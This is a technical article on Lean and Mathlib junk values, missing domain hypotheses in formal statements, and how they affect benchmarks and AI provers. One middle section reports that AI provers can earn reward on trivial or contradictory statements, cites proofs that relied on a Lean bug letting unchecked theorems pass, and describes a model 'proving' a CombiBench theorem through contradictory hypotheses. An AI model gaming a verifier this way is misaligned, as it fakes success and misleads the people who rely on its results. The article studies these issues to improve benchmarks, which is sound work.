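5. The proof still has two gaps, one for each condition. The program fills them from the assumption that x is in the domain, and Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

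On this domain, the formula simplifies to −1/x. Mathlib's log x is log |x|, so the domain includes negative numbers, where log(3/x) ordinarily has no real value. In Mathlib, 3/0 is 0, so the two conditions in step 4 are equivalent.

Mathlib's `fun_prop` tactic already proves differentiability, but the user has to supply conditions such as x ≠ 0, which Shahin's program infers.

Shahin tested the program on 500 randomly generated functions, built from whole numbers, powers of x, the four arithmetic operations, sin, cos, tan and log. The program differentiated all of them, in a median time of about 0.18 seconds, and the kernel accepted every proof. For 67 functions the derivative formula was valid everywhere, and the other 433 had a restricted domain.

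Each proof has the form "if x is in the domain, then ...", so a domain that contains no numbers would make it vacuous. Shahin evaluated each of the 433 restricted domains at 4,000 points between −20 and 20, using Mathlib's values for division by zero and logarithms. All but one contained at least one of the points. The exception came from this function:

log(log((84 + (−84)) · (−98 − x⁶) · (29 − x)))

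The factor 84 + (−84) is 0, so the product is 0. The rule for the inner log requires the product to be nonzero, so the certificate is vacuous. In Lean, log 0 is 0, so the function and its derivative are 0 everywhere. The program doesn't detect this because it follows the written form of the function and doesn't check whether a condition can hold.

A shorter function with the same problem is 1/(x − x), which Shahin also discusses:

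```lean
-- the computed condition is x - x ≠ 0, so any derivative "works"
example (x c : ℝ) (hx : x - x ≠ 0) :
    HasDerivAt (fun y : ℝ => 1 / (y - y)) c x :=
  absurd (sub_self x) hx

-- in fact the function is 0 everywhere, and so is its derivative
example (x : ℝ) : HasDerivAt (fun y : ℝ => 1 / (y - y)) 0 x := by
  have h : (fun y : ℝ => 1 / (y - y)) = fun _ => 0 := by
    funext y
    simp
  rw [h]
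  exact hasDerivAt_const x 0
```

A vacuous certificate can't lead to a wrong derivative at any point, because using it there requires a proof that the point is in the domain. But a reader may see a derivative with a verified proof and overlook the condition. Shahin suggests simplifying each domain and rejecting it if it reduces to "false", or storing a proof that the domain contains at least one point. A stronger check would require the domain to be open as well as nonempty, so that the formula holds throughout some interval.

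The test found only one empty domain in 433, but it used random formulas, which are not a sample of the statements people write. It also didn't check whether a domain was too small. For example, in Lean, x²/x equals x for every x, including 0, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. The quotient rule still adds the condition x ≠ 0, so the certificate gives no information about the derivative at 0.

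## What audits and AI provers show about missing hypotheses in analysis

Shahin's program works out the conditions for a derivative automatically, but formal problem sets are usually written without such help. People and language models have translated thousands of textbook exercises and competition problems into Lean, and AI provers train on the results. If the translator omits a needed hypothesis, the prover works on whatever the statement means without it.

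### When Lean's verdict is the reward

AI provers learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a proof, Lean checks it, and training makes successful behavior more likely. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the model receives a reward of 1 if Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise, regardless of what the statement means.

A prover can therefore earn the full reward for a trivial statement without doing the intended mathematics. For example, the unguarded claim that f' = −f² has a solution on the whole real line with f(−1) = −1 has a very short proof using 1/x. If the statement is false, such as the claim that the Lean integral of sin x / x over (0, ∞) equals π/2, every attempt earns −1, even one that contains all the right mathematics.

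The ByteDance team filtered its training problems, which removed some false and trivial statements. It ran an earlier version of the model on each statement, then dropped those the model proved more than three times and those it could not prove under any prompting strategy. This removes false statements, because they cannot be proved, and trivial statements whose trick the model finds reliably. A trivial statement can survive if the model finds the trick only occasionally, and reinforcement learning would then make the model use the trick more often.

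Provers sometimes exploit weaknesses in how people test them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug, which later versions fixed, let Lean report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. A badly translated statement is harder to fix because the kernel does accept the proof.

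### How the audit tests for a guard

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of formal problems that researchers use as benchmarks for AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their main tools are small Lean programs that examine each statement for risky operations. For √(x + 1), the check goes as follows:

1. The program finds the square root and constructs its guard, 0 ≤ x + 1.
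2. It tries to prove the guard from the statement's hypotheses with three tactics: `assumption`, which looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp`, and `omega`, which does arithmetic with integers and natural numbers.
3. If a tactic succeeds, the program accepts the expression. Otherwise it reports a finding.

Trying to prove a guard works better than searching the hypotheses for its text. If a statement divides by a natural number b and assumes 0 < b, the program can derive b ≠ 0. But the tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that hold, so the program still flags many properly guarded expressions. For example, if x is a real number with the hypothesis 2 < x, the program would probably flag 1/x, because x ≠ 0 is not among the hypotheses and `omega` doesn't handle real numbers.

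A finding is therefore only a warning. Even when a guard is missing, the omission may be harmless. For example, log(x²) = 2 log x holds for every real x in Mathlib, but the checker flags it because it requires 0 < x² and 0 < x and can prove neither.

The auditors labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand. They found no guard in 42 cases and a guard that the program had missed in the other 13. The labels record only whether a guard exists, so some of the 42 omissions may be harmless.

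### What the 4,833 findings cover

The audit covers 10,318 problems in 13 released variants of the five benchmarks. The table totals the findings for each benchmark. "Analytic" means an inverse, square root or logarithm without a proved guard, and "certified" means that Lean confirmed a serious defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses.

| Benchmark | Variants | Findings | Analytic | Certified |
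|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 3,463 | 384 | 147 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 370 | 19 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 149 | 16 | 6 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 773 | 121 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4,833 | 540 | 398 |

These totals count many problems more than once. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same formal statements, divided differently into training and test problems, so each of their 16 analytic findings appears twice. One FormalMath variant is a selection of 425 problems from the other. Keeping only the full FormalMath, ProverBench, the corrected ProofNet#, one of the two identical miniF2F variants and CombiBench reduces the 540 analytic findings to 394, 351 of them in FormalMath. Dividing 540 by 10,318 would also not give an error rate, because one statement can produce several findings and a finding may be a false alarm.

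The 398 certified findings (399 in the paper's running text) give stronger evidence of defects but little information about junk values. Half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, which are facts that a problem file asserts without proof. Another 79 are counterexamples. The search for counterexamples uses propositions that Lean can decide by calculation and small ranges such as the integers from −10 to 10, so it cannot find the step function or the harmonic series, which refute many unguarded statements in analysis.

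The larger gap is that the analytic checker covers inverses, square roots and logarithms, but not derivatives, integrals, infinite sums or suprema. The audit therefore gives no estimate of how often formal problems omit a needed `Integrable`, `Summable`, differentiability or `BddAbove` hypothesis.

Extending the method to these operations would be difficult. A checker would have to prove `Summable` for every `∑'`, and no general procedure does that. For the Flint Hills series, summability is itself an open problem. The nonzero test could at least dismiss some warnings with little computation.

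The figures for ProverBench are also inconsistent. The main table lists 19 analytic findings for the benchmark's 325 problems, while an appendix lists 151, which a language model then filtered down to 83. The counts for division by zero differ too, at 81 and 187. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which may come from different versions of the checker, so neither set of counts reliably measures how many ProverBench statements lack a domain condition.

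### Scores before and after repair

To see whether defects change benchmark scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the 20 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

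The zero was inevitable because the flawed statements are unprovable. Most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these two small models, so leaving the flawed versions in a benchmark would have lowered their scores by 2 or 3 points out of 20. A stronger prover would have lost more. Li and colleagues report that their prover Maestro solves 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition. With so few problems left, a few false statements can account for much of what remains unsolved.

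Weak statements, by contrast, raise scores. The auditors also compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, in which people had repaired statements that were weaker than the original problems, and the provers' pass rates fell after the repair. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects on the overall score can partly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

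The test was small and not specific to analysis. None of these papers reports an equivalent experiment on problems that lack only an `Integrable` or `Summable` hypothesis.

### A judge that asks for Integrable and Summable

ByteDance's prover checks the lemmas it generates on the way to a proof for missing hypotheses in analysis.

For a hard theorem, one language model writes an informal proof. A second model, the sketch model, turns it into a Lean outline that states several lemmas without proof and shows how they imply the theorem. A third model then tries to prove or disprove each lemma.

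Lean can check that the lemmas would imply the theorem, but not whether the lemmas are true. The sketch model's reward therefore combines Lean's verdict with the opinion of a language model. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, an outline earns 1 if it meets all of these conditions, and −1 otherwise:

- It contains at least three lemmas.
- Its Lean verification score is at least 0.
- Its quality score from the language-model judge is at least 0.7.

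If the judge finds any lemma mathematically invalid, the quality score is −1 and the outline fails.

The prompt for checking a lemma has a section on infinite operators. For an integral, the judge must check for `Integrable` or `IntegrableOn`, especially on an unbounded domain. A continuous function on a compact domain counts as safe. For an infinite sum, the judge must check for `Summable` and whether the value 0 would cause a contradiction, for instance because the lemma bounds a positive number above by the sum of a divergent series. The judge must also reject any lemma that fails only because of a junk value. A second prompt, used to score the outline as a whole, repeats the check for derivatives and sums.

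These are sensible questions, but the instructions could lead the judge to reject true lemmas. For example, the rule ∫(c · f) = c · ∫f needs no integrability hypothesis for real-valued f. According to the prompt, however, an integral without that hypothesis is probably undefined, and a statement missing a necessary precondition is incorrect. A careful judge would notice that the precondition isn't necessary here. The prompt's list of junk values doesn't help with this, and its entry for logarithms of negative numbers is wrong.

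The first prompt has no equivalent warning about lemmas that are true only because of a junk value. A lemma that bounds the sum of a divergent series by 1 is provable in Lean, and the instructions would lead the judge to mark it correct. This is reasonable for a lemma inside a proof, because Lean still checks that the lemmas imply the final theorem, so a trivial lemma can't make the theorem wrong. A false lemma is a bigger problem, since the prover may spend hours on it before giving up.

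The same reasoning doesn't apply to the final theorem, because both prompts take its formal statement as given and neither includes a check that it expresses the original problem. Before testing the system on problems by Paul Erdős, the team removed some statements with known errors. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the system still proved trivial or simplified versions of some problems because of faulty formalization. The paper lists 15 solved problems but not the faulty ones, so readers can't tell whether any of the faults came from a missing hypothesis in analysis. There is also no separate figure for how often the judge catches a missing `Integrable` or `Summable` hypothesis.

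### How well language models detect a bad translation

The model in *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks a top-level Lean statement against the informal problem. If the two disagree, it identifies the type of error, locates it and proposes a correction.

The classification has 28 types of error in three groups. Semantic errors change the mathematics, for example by confusing two quantifiers. Constraint errors misstate the conditions, for example by leaving out a premise. Implementation errors occur when Lean interprets an expression differently from a mathematician. These include truncated subtraction and division of whole numbers, and operators that apply in an unexpected order.

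A forgotten `Integrable` hypothesis would normally count as a missing premise, along with every other forgotten assumption, so the score for missing premises would not measure how well the model detects junk integrals.

To make training data, the researchers started with 17,825 pairs they considered correct and had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors into the Lean statements. On a test set made the same way, their 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 0.88 for deciding whether a pair agrees and 0.71 for naming the type of error. F1 combines the share of the model's rejections that are right with the share of bad statements it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model in the comparison, also scored 0.88 on the first task but only 0.475 on the second.

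The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 73% of the pairs in the data contain an error and a program that rejected every pair would score about 0.84. The model's main advantage over such a program is that it can name the error.

It also did much worse on errors that nobody had inserted on purpose. On ConsistencyCheck, a set of expert-labeled statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, it scored 0.596, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.740. The seed data may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues left out miniF2F and ProofNet because of their known defects, but took correct examples from FormalMath, ProverBench and CombiBench. The audit found certified defects in variants of all three.

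The auditors also tested language models on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error for each, and got similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it flagged were real. That is good enough to produce a list for a human reviewer, who would still have to discard most of it.

### Four documented defects

A few published cases show what these errors look like in practice. The first is a Putnam problem from 2017. Let

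f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + ...,

where every coefficient is 0 or 1. The problem is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. Li and colleagues found that the PutnamBench version has `f 1/2` in its conclusion. Lean applies f before dividing, so this means f(1)/2, and the formal statement is false:

1. If only finitely many coefficients were 1, f(2/3) would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3. But 3/2 is not such a fraction, so infinitely many coefficients are 1.
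2. At x = 1, the series therefore adds infinitely many 1s. It is not summable, and Lean gives f(1) the value 0.
3. So f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

A refutation also needs coefficients that satisfy f(2/3) = 3/2. To find them, we go through the powers 1, 2/3, 4/9, ... in order and take each one that doesn't push the total above 3/2. This gives 1 + 4/9 + ..., which converges to 3/2 because each power is smaller than the sum of the later ones.

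The following code checks steps 2 and 3:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (c : ℕ → ℝ) (hc : ∀ N, ∃ n ≥ N, c n = 1) :
    ¬ Irrational ((∑' n, c n * (1 : ℝ) ^ n) / 2) := by
  have h : ¬ Summable fun n => c n * (1 : ℝ) ^ n := by
    intro hs
    have h1 := hs.tendsto_atTop_zero.eventually_lt_const one_pos
    obtain ⟨N, hN⟩ := Filter.eventually_atTop.mp h1
    obtain ⟨n, hn, hn1⟩ := hc N
    have h2 := hN n hn
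    simp [hn1] at h2
  intro hi
  exact hi.ne_zero (by rw [tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable h, zero_div])
```

The fix is to write `f (1/2)`. The original left out the parentheses, so the series was evaluated at a point where it diverges. No `Summable` hypothesis is needed, because with coefficients 0 and 1 the series always converges at 1/2 and 2/3.

The second case does involve a missing guard, and it makes the statement trivial. Erdős Problem 480 concerns a sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, ... between 0 and 1. The question is whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

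|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that a formal version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. The pairs with n = 0 then count. For these, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and the right side is 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean. So every m gives a valid pair, for any sequence at all:

```lean
example (x : ℕ → ℝ) :
    {p : ℕ × ℕ | p.1 ≠ 0 ∧
      |x (p.1 + p.2) - x p.1| ≤ 1 / (Real.sqrt 5 * p.2)}.Infinite := by
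  apply Set.infinite_of_injective_forall_mem
    (f := fun k : ℕ => ((k + 1, 0) : ℕ × ℕ))
  · intro a b h
    simpa using h
  · intro k
    simp
```

The proof never uses the assumption that the numbers lie between 0 and 1. An unused hypothesis like this is often a sign that a statement is weaker than its author intended. Replacing m ≠ 0 with n ≠ 0 restores the intended question.

The third case, from FormalMath, confuses an indefinite integral with a definite one. The informal problem is to find the indefinite integral of −1/(3 sin⁶(x/3)), so the answer ends in "+ C". The Lean statement uses `∫ x, ...`, which is the integral over the whole real line. Near 0 the integrand behaves like −243/x⁶, so it is not integrable, and Lean gives the integral the junk value 0. The statement would be false with any other value too, because C is arbitrary and one fixed number cannot equal an expression plus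 C for every C.

Changing "for every C" to "for some C" would make things worse, because any number equals the expression plus some C. The right repair is to state a derivative. According to the definitions of Wang and colleagues, a formal statement should express an antiderivative as `deriv F = f`. That is better than an integral, but it still admits the step function as an antiderivative of 0. `HasDerivAt` avoids this:

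```lean
noncomputable def cotThird (x : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  Real.cos (x / 3) / Real.sin (x / 3)

def Antiderivative921 : Prop :=
  ∀ C x : ℝ, Real.sin (x / 3) ≠ 0 →
    HasDerivAt (fun y : ℝ => cotThird y + 2 / 3 * cotThird y ^ 3
        + 1 / 5 * cotThird y ^ 5 + C)
      (-1 / (3 * Real.sin (x / 3) ^ 6)) x
```

The last case comes from linear algebra, but the same thing can happen with an integral or a supremum. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a lemma that used `Module.finrank`, which gives the dimension of a vector space as a natural number and has the junk value 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. The lemma had a hypothesis that is false when V has `finrank` 0, as a hypothesis like "the dimension of W is less than the dimension of V" would be. The formal lemma therefore did not apply to infinite-dimensional V, although the informal lemma allowed such spaces.

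This lemma was true and took real work to prove. Its hypotheses could be satisfied, so the project's tests for vacuous statements would not have caught the problem. The fix was to compare dimensions as cardinal numbers, which distinguish infinite sizes and have no junk value for infinite-dimensional spaces.

The project now adds hypotheses that rule out Mathlib's junk values and tries not to introduce new junk values of its own. *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical analysis, usually represents a function as total but states the intended domain explicitly, and it adds assumptions that textbooks leave out, such as that a set is nonempty. Following rules like these prevents more errors than searching for errors later, if the translator knows which operations need extra hypotheses.

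### Have AI provers exploited a junk value?

In one of these cases, an AI system used a junk value in a formal proof, and this helped to expose an error. Maestro refuted the faulty Putnam statement with a proof that Lean accepted, and the refutation depends on the divergent sum being 0. Maestro refuted 22 benchmark statements in all, two of them in PutnamBench.

It would be worrying if a model received credit for proving a trivial statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show one such proof, but it is from combinatorics. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word with minimal period N. An early CombiBench version expressed minimality by assuming that no N' < N is a period, when it should have assumed this only for 0 < N' < N. Every word is unchanged by a shift of 0, so 0 always counts as a period and the hypotheses contradict each other. A model used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem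 without any combinatorics.

Problem 480 is closer to analysis. The auditors cite it as an error that AI systems helped to uncover, but they don't show a proof, so it is unclear whether a model used the pairs with n = 0.

There is so far no confirmed example of a model earning credit through a missing guard on a derivative, integral, infinite sum or supremum. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the audit's checkers don't cover these operations and ByteDance's team did not list the faulty statements that its system proved. The correction histories of PutnamBench, ProofNet#, miniF2F and Formal Conjectures might reveal examples if each corrected statement were compared with any proof that a model had already produced for the old version.

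## The case for and against returning zero

A missing guard does harm only because the operation still returns a number when the guard fails. Mathlib's designers had other choices. For the derivative of f at x, a library could:

- require a proof that f is differentiable at x as an extra argument
- return an optional value, which is either a number or a marker for "no value"
- return a partially defined function, which has its domain attached
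- return 0

For years, Mathlib's contributors have defended returning zero when a value doesn't exist, mostly because it makes proofs shorter. That advantage may matter less now that AI agents can write long proofs with little effort. At least two recent projects avoid junk values in their definitions.

### One fraction in four designs

When Boldt asked whether the advantages of junk values outweighed the risk of misreading, Jireh Loreaux answered with the exercise of writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) using `divp`, a second division operation in Mathlib that requires evidence that the denominator has an inverse. The fraction equals 15/22, and none of its denominators is zero. The code below shows how to write it in three of the designs and gives the definition for the fourth, with a simplified `divBy` in place of `divp`.

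```lean
import Mathlib

-- return 0 when the denominator is 0
example : ℚ := 1 / (2 / 3 + 4 / 5)

-- require a proof that the denominator is not 0
def divBy (a b : ℚ) (_ : b ≠ 0) : ℚ := a / b

example : ℚ :=
  divBy 1 (divBy 2 3 (by norm_num) + divBy 4 5 (by norm_num))
    (by norm_num [divBy])

-- return an optional value
def divOpt (a b : ℚ) : Option ℚ := if b = 0 then none else some (a / b)

example : Option ℚ := do
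  let x ← divOpt 2 3
  let y ← divOpt 4 5
  divOpt 1 (x + y)

-- return a value together with its domain
def divPart (a b : ℚ) : Part ℚ := ⟨b ≠ 0, fun _ => a / b⟩

example (b : ℚ) : (divPart 1 b).Dom ↔ b ≠ 0 := Iff.rfl
```

With proof-carrying division, dividing by 2/3 + 4/5 requires three proofs, showing that 3, 5 and the sum are not 0. In Boldt's thread, Loreaux posted a trick that lets Lean find the proofs for the numerals 3 and 5 automatically, but the sum still needed its own proof. He wasn't sure the trick belonged in Mathlib.

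The optional version needs no proofs, but we have to unpack 2/3 and 4/5 before we can add them. Comparisons have the same problem. In Inoue's thread *Lean does not panic when division by zero* (2025), Kenny Lau wrote the inequality 0 < √(1 + √2) with an optional square root and noted that `<` would need a new definition too.

Partially defined values have similar drawbacks, but they let users state where a formula is defined, which total functions don't. Trebor Huang asked in the same thread how to state that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Mathlib's ordinary operations give the formula a value at every x, but Lau gave a short proof using `Part`, the type in the last definition above. However, partial values make equations less clear. Yury Kudryashov pointed out that "left side = right side" could mean that both sides are defined and equal, or only that if the right side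 is defined, then the left side is too and has the same value.

Tang (2025), in *Unsatisfying conventions?*, asked why Mathlib's derivative doesn't take values in the real numbers plus an extra element called "undefined". Loreaux replied that we could then no longer differentiate twice. Differentiation would turn a function from ℝ to ℝ into a function from ℝ to `Option ℝ`, which it doesn't accept as input. Users would want a second operation that takes a proof that the function is differentiable and returns an ordinary function, so they would be passing proofs around again.

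### Why rewriting breaks

Meiburg and colleagues report that division in earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator is nonzero, and that the community moved away from this because of "dependent rewrites". The problem appears in very small examples, such as replacing 2t − t with t in a formula that contains 1/(2t − t).

With ordinary division, the tactic `rw` makes the replacement and the proof is finished. With proof-carrying division, the formula is `divBy 1 (2 * t - t) hd`, where `hd` is a proof that 2t − t ≠ 0. Replacing only the denominator gives `divBy 1 t hd`, which Lean rejects because `hd` is about 2t − t and the function now needs a proof about t. The error message is "motive is not type correct". The user can avoid it with a lemma that takes both proofs:

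```lean
example (t : ℚ) (h : 2 * t - t = t) : 1 / (2 * t - t) = 1 / t := by
  rw [h]

theorem divBy_congr {a b c : ℚ} (hb : b ≠ 0) (hc : c ≠ 0) (h : b = c) :
    divBy a b hb = divBy a c hc := by
  subst h
  rfl
```

The tactic `simp` can often adjust the proof by itself, so the difficulty is only a nuisance. But it arises whenever a denominator changes, which happens on almost every line of a calculation.

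Eric Wieser described a related drawback in Voss's thread. Mathlib has two unions of finite sets, the usual one and `disjUnion`, which requires a proof that the sets are disjoint. With `disjUnion`, the rule that a sum over the union equals the sum over the first set plus the sum over the second needs no hypothesis, because the expression already contains the proof. But using the rule from right to left has to produce a union, and the two separate sums don't supply the proof of disjointness. Libraries therefore often need two versions of each such lemma.

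Other systems get the computer to find the proofs. In Agda, division takes the proof that the divisor is nonzero as an implicit argument, which Agda tries to infer, according to a message by Dominic Mulligan quoted in *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mario, 2015). *ZFLean* (2026), a framework for set theory inside Lean, deliberately avoids junk values when applying a function. Each application needs a proof that the point is in the domain, and two special tactics supply it automatically. It is unclear how well this would work for analysis. To Kevin Buzzard, it seemed hard in general to automate proofs of even "obvious" facts, such as that xy is nonzero if x and y are, or that √(x² + 1) is never 0. For a derivative or an infinite sum, the proof may be the hardest part of the problem.

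### Hiding the value

Voss's own proposal was to keep total functions but hide the junk value, so that 1/0 would be some real number but nobody could prove which. This would block a few of the trivial proofs. For example, we could no longer prove that x/y = y has a solution by setting y = 0.

Gabriel Ebner pointed out that hiding the junk value would not block every proof about division by zero. If every operation used the same hidden value, we could still prove that x/0 equals the remainder of x on division by 0. Even with a separate hidden value for each operation, we could prove that (a/b)² + 1 > 0 when b = 0, because the inequality holds whatever real number a/b is.

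Hiding the value would also lose useful theorems. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds at c = 0 only because all three quotients are 0. If they were unknown numbers, nobody could prove the rule for c = 0. By the end of the discussion, Voss had come to accept n/0 = 0.

A more drastic option is to change the logic so that a statement about 1/0 is neither true nor false. Paulson objects that this confuses mathematics with computation and gives up classical logic without gaining the technical benefits of intuitionistic logic.

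### The contributors' defence

The main argument for returning 0 is that users have fewer side conditions to prove. Michael Rothgang, who formalizes differential geometry, described in Tang's thread the work required without this convenience. He uses charts, which are maps defined only on part of a space, and spends much of his time repeatedly proving that a point lies where a chart is meaningful, a step he would hardly mention on paper.

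A good junk value also lets a theorem drop its hypothesis altogether, as with the change-of-variables formula. Rothgang's explanation is that some theorems are true in ordinary mathematics and happen to be true in the degenerate case as well, if the library chooses the value carefully. Loreaux's favorite example is that the inverse of the inverse of x is x, for every x including 0. This rule leaves no choice about the value of 0⁻¹:

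1. Suppose that 0⁻¹ is some nonzero number c.
2. By the rule, c⁻¹ is then 0.
3. But c is nonzero, so c · c⁻¹ must be 1, and c · 0 is 0.

So 0⁻¹ has to be 0. Johan Commelin agreed that x/0 = 0 makes sense algebraically but added that it is garbage topologically, because 1/x doesn't approach 0 as x approaches 0.

The defenders also stress that no proof becomes invalid. That is correct, but it answers only the worry about soundness.

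In Voss's thread, Reid Barton disputed that junk values save work. He argued that an author who writes a/b nearly always needs b ≠ 0 somewhere, since the expression would otherwise have no point. The proof that b ≠ 0 might as well be part of the expression, where automation can find it. He was fairly convinced that "the mathlib wisdom on this is just wrong", though he didn't expect it to change.

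His argument is strongest for a single calculation with known numbers and weaker for a general lemma such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, where whoever states it has no particular c in mind and doesn't need the hypothesis c ≠ 0.

### Boldt's objection and the replies

Boldt accepted that junk values lead to no wrong proofs. He still objected that a mathematician who reads a formula for an integral will assume that the function is integrable, even though a Lean theorem may not guarantee it.

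Loreaux, Riccardo Brasca and Etienne Marion did not deny that people misread statements. Loreaux replied that the contributors were "pretty convinced" that the convention was worth some misinterpretation. Brasca said that experience had taught them the same, because alternatives that look better at first turn out worse. Marion suggested that anyone who is unsure add the hypotheses they would expect on paper.

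Buzzard had argued more broadly in Voss's thread that readers have to check every definition in a formal statement anyway, not just division. This is true, but a familiar symbol such as `/` or `∫` doesn't prompt readers to look up its definition the way an unfamiliar name does.

Wieser's rule is that leaving out a condition such as x ≠ 0 can weaken a proved theorem that says "there is an x", but not one that begins "for all x". A reader can add the condition to a "for all" theorem, and the theorem still holds. But Lean accepts a proof that some x satisfies 2/x = 3/x, with x = 0 as the witness. The rule is useful for missing hypotheses, but it doesn't cover conditions that belong in the conclusion. For example, a theorem that every series of a certain kind has sum at most 1 doesn't establish that any of those series converges, even though it begins with "for all".

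Brasca said in Inoue's thread that mathematics has no such thing as "being undefined", and Hanson replied that mathematicians use the idea all the time. Voss then gave perhaps the most candid justification, which is that theorem provers are not yet good enough to handle partial functions comfortably, so 1/0 = 0 is "an acceptable trade-off".

### A library that avoids new junk values

AutoIP is a Lean library for inverse problems, which involve finding the cause x of a measured effect y = Tx. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Christian Clason and three colleagues describe how they wrote the library's definitions and theorems in ordinary mathematical language, then had AI agents translate them into Lean and prove the theorems. The library has about 22,000 lines. They estimate that one premium Claude subscription for three months would have covered the whole development.

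People read AutoIP's statements and never need to read its proofs. Clason and colleagues therefore aim to define each new function only where it is meaningful, and their theorems include hypotheses that rule out Mathlib's junk values. This reverses the usual trade-off by making the proofs longer, which they consider unimportant because agents write them.

Their simplest example of the danger is the `finrank` lemma from the previous section. Let U and V be subspaces of a Hilbert space, with U finite-dimensional and dim U < dim V. Then V contains a nonzero vector orthogonal to U. The agents first translated the hypothesis dim U < dim V as `finrank U < finrank V`.

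Let U be a line and V the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The lemma on paper applies, and there are plenty of vectors orthogonal to the line. In Lean the hypothesis becomes 1 < 0, because `finrank V` is a junk 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the hypothesis restricts the lemma to finite-dimensional V:

```lean
example {V : Type*} [AddCommGroup V] [Module ℝ V] (n : ℕ)
    (h : n < Module.finrank ℝ V) : Module.Finite ℝ V :=
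  Module.finite_of_finrank_pos ((Nat.zero_le n).trans_lt h)
```

Here the nonzero test excludes spaces that the author meant to include, whereas with an integral it is useful because it excludes unintended functions. Applying Wieser's rule would not reveal this problem, since U and V both fall under an outermost "for all".

AutoIP has automatic tests for vacuous theorems. For each statement, a program generates two tasks, and an agent has to find one case where the hypotheses hold and another where they fail. The faulty lemma would have passed, because in three-dimensional space a line U and a plane V satisfy its hypothesis (1 < 2), while two lines don't (1 < 1 is false). Exposing the error would take a test that requires an infinite-dimensional V, and anyone who thought to write one would already suspect `finrank`.

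### The Moore–Penrose inverse

The equation Tx = y may have no solution, or many. The Moore–Penrose inverse T† picks the best available x: among those that bring Tx as close as possible to y, it returns the shortest. In infinite dimensions there may be no best x. Let T divide the n-th entry of a square-summable sequence by n, and take

y = (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...).

The only candidate is x = (1, 1, 1, ...), which is not square-summable. Sequences that agree with it for the first n entries and are 0 afterwards bring Tx as close to y as we like, so no square-summable x minimizes the distance between Tx and y.

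The agents' first definition followed Mathlib's choose-or-zero pattern, so T†y was 0 for this y. This made T† nonlinear. Let e be the sequence (1, 0, 0, ...). Then T†e = e, because Te = e. But e is also the sum of y and e − y, and T† sends both to 0, so adding the results gives 0 instead of e. The sum rule for derivatives failed in the same way for |x| and x − |x|.

Linearity was therefore available only through two lemmas, each of which assumed that y is in the domain of T†. According to Clason and colleagues, every use of T† had to repeat that hypothesis and derive the same facts again. They replaced the function with a partially defined linear map, a type Mathlib already has. The map is linear on its domain by construction and has no value outside it. Applying it still requires a proof that y is in the domain, but the proof is now part of the expression.

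This supports Barton's view better than any argument in the forum threads, because the junk value here didn't eliminate any hypotheses and created extra work. But this is only one case, and Clason and colleagues attribute much of the problem to their own text, which introduced T† inside a theorem and described it in two ways. The agents used the description that didn't mention linearity.

Scott Armstrong, who uses agents to formalize research papers, has a similar rule. Clason and colleagues report that the instructions he published in October 2026, alongside the blog post *Autoformalization is now very easy*, forbid definitions from introducing junk values. Proofs may stay unfinished while the statements are being settled, but definitions may not. His agents must also justify each hypothesis of a formal theorem by citing its source in the paper. That check would have missed the `finrank`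 error too, because the hypothesis does come from the source.

### Do cheap proofs weaken the original reason?

Loreaux told Tang that returning 0 moves the burden "away from writing the expression to using/proving things about it". The argument about side conditions is much weaker if agents do the proving, because an agent can prove b ≠ 0 as often as needed and can cope with a failed rewrite.

The other half of his remark becomes more important, because people still read the statements, and `1 / (2 / 3 + 4 / 5)` is easier to read than the version with three proofs inside it. When proofs are easy to produce, the case for adding guard hypotheses to theorems is therefore clearer than the case for replacing Mathlib's operations. AutoIP keeps the operations it takes from Mathlib and adds hypotheses, and it uses partial functions only for new definitions.

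Readers, including AI reviewers, also have to know the junk value of everything in a statement, a burden that Loreaux's remark leaves out. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) contains a prompt for a language model that compares formal statements with informal ones, and the prompt has to include the conventions that division by zero gives 0 and that the integral of a conditionally convergent function is 0. Under AutoIP's rules, new definitions don't add to the junk values that readers must know.

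The evidence for switching is still thin. AutoIP covers settled textbook material, and Clason and colleagues don't measure how much longer its proofs became. Agents are also least reliable at writing definitions, which matter most here. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of an agent-written formalization, found that definitions were the formalization's weakest point. In AutoIP, an AI reviewer accepted the first version of the Moore–Penrose inverse.

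### What a change would cost existing users

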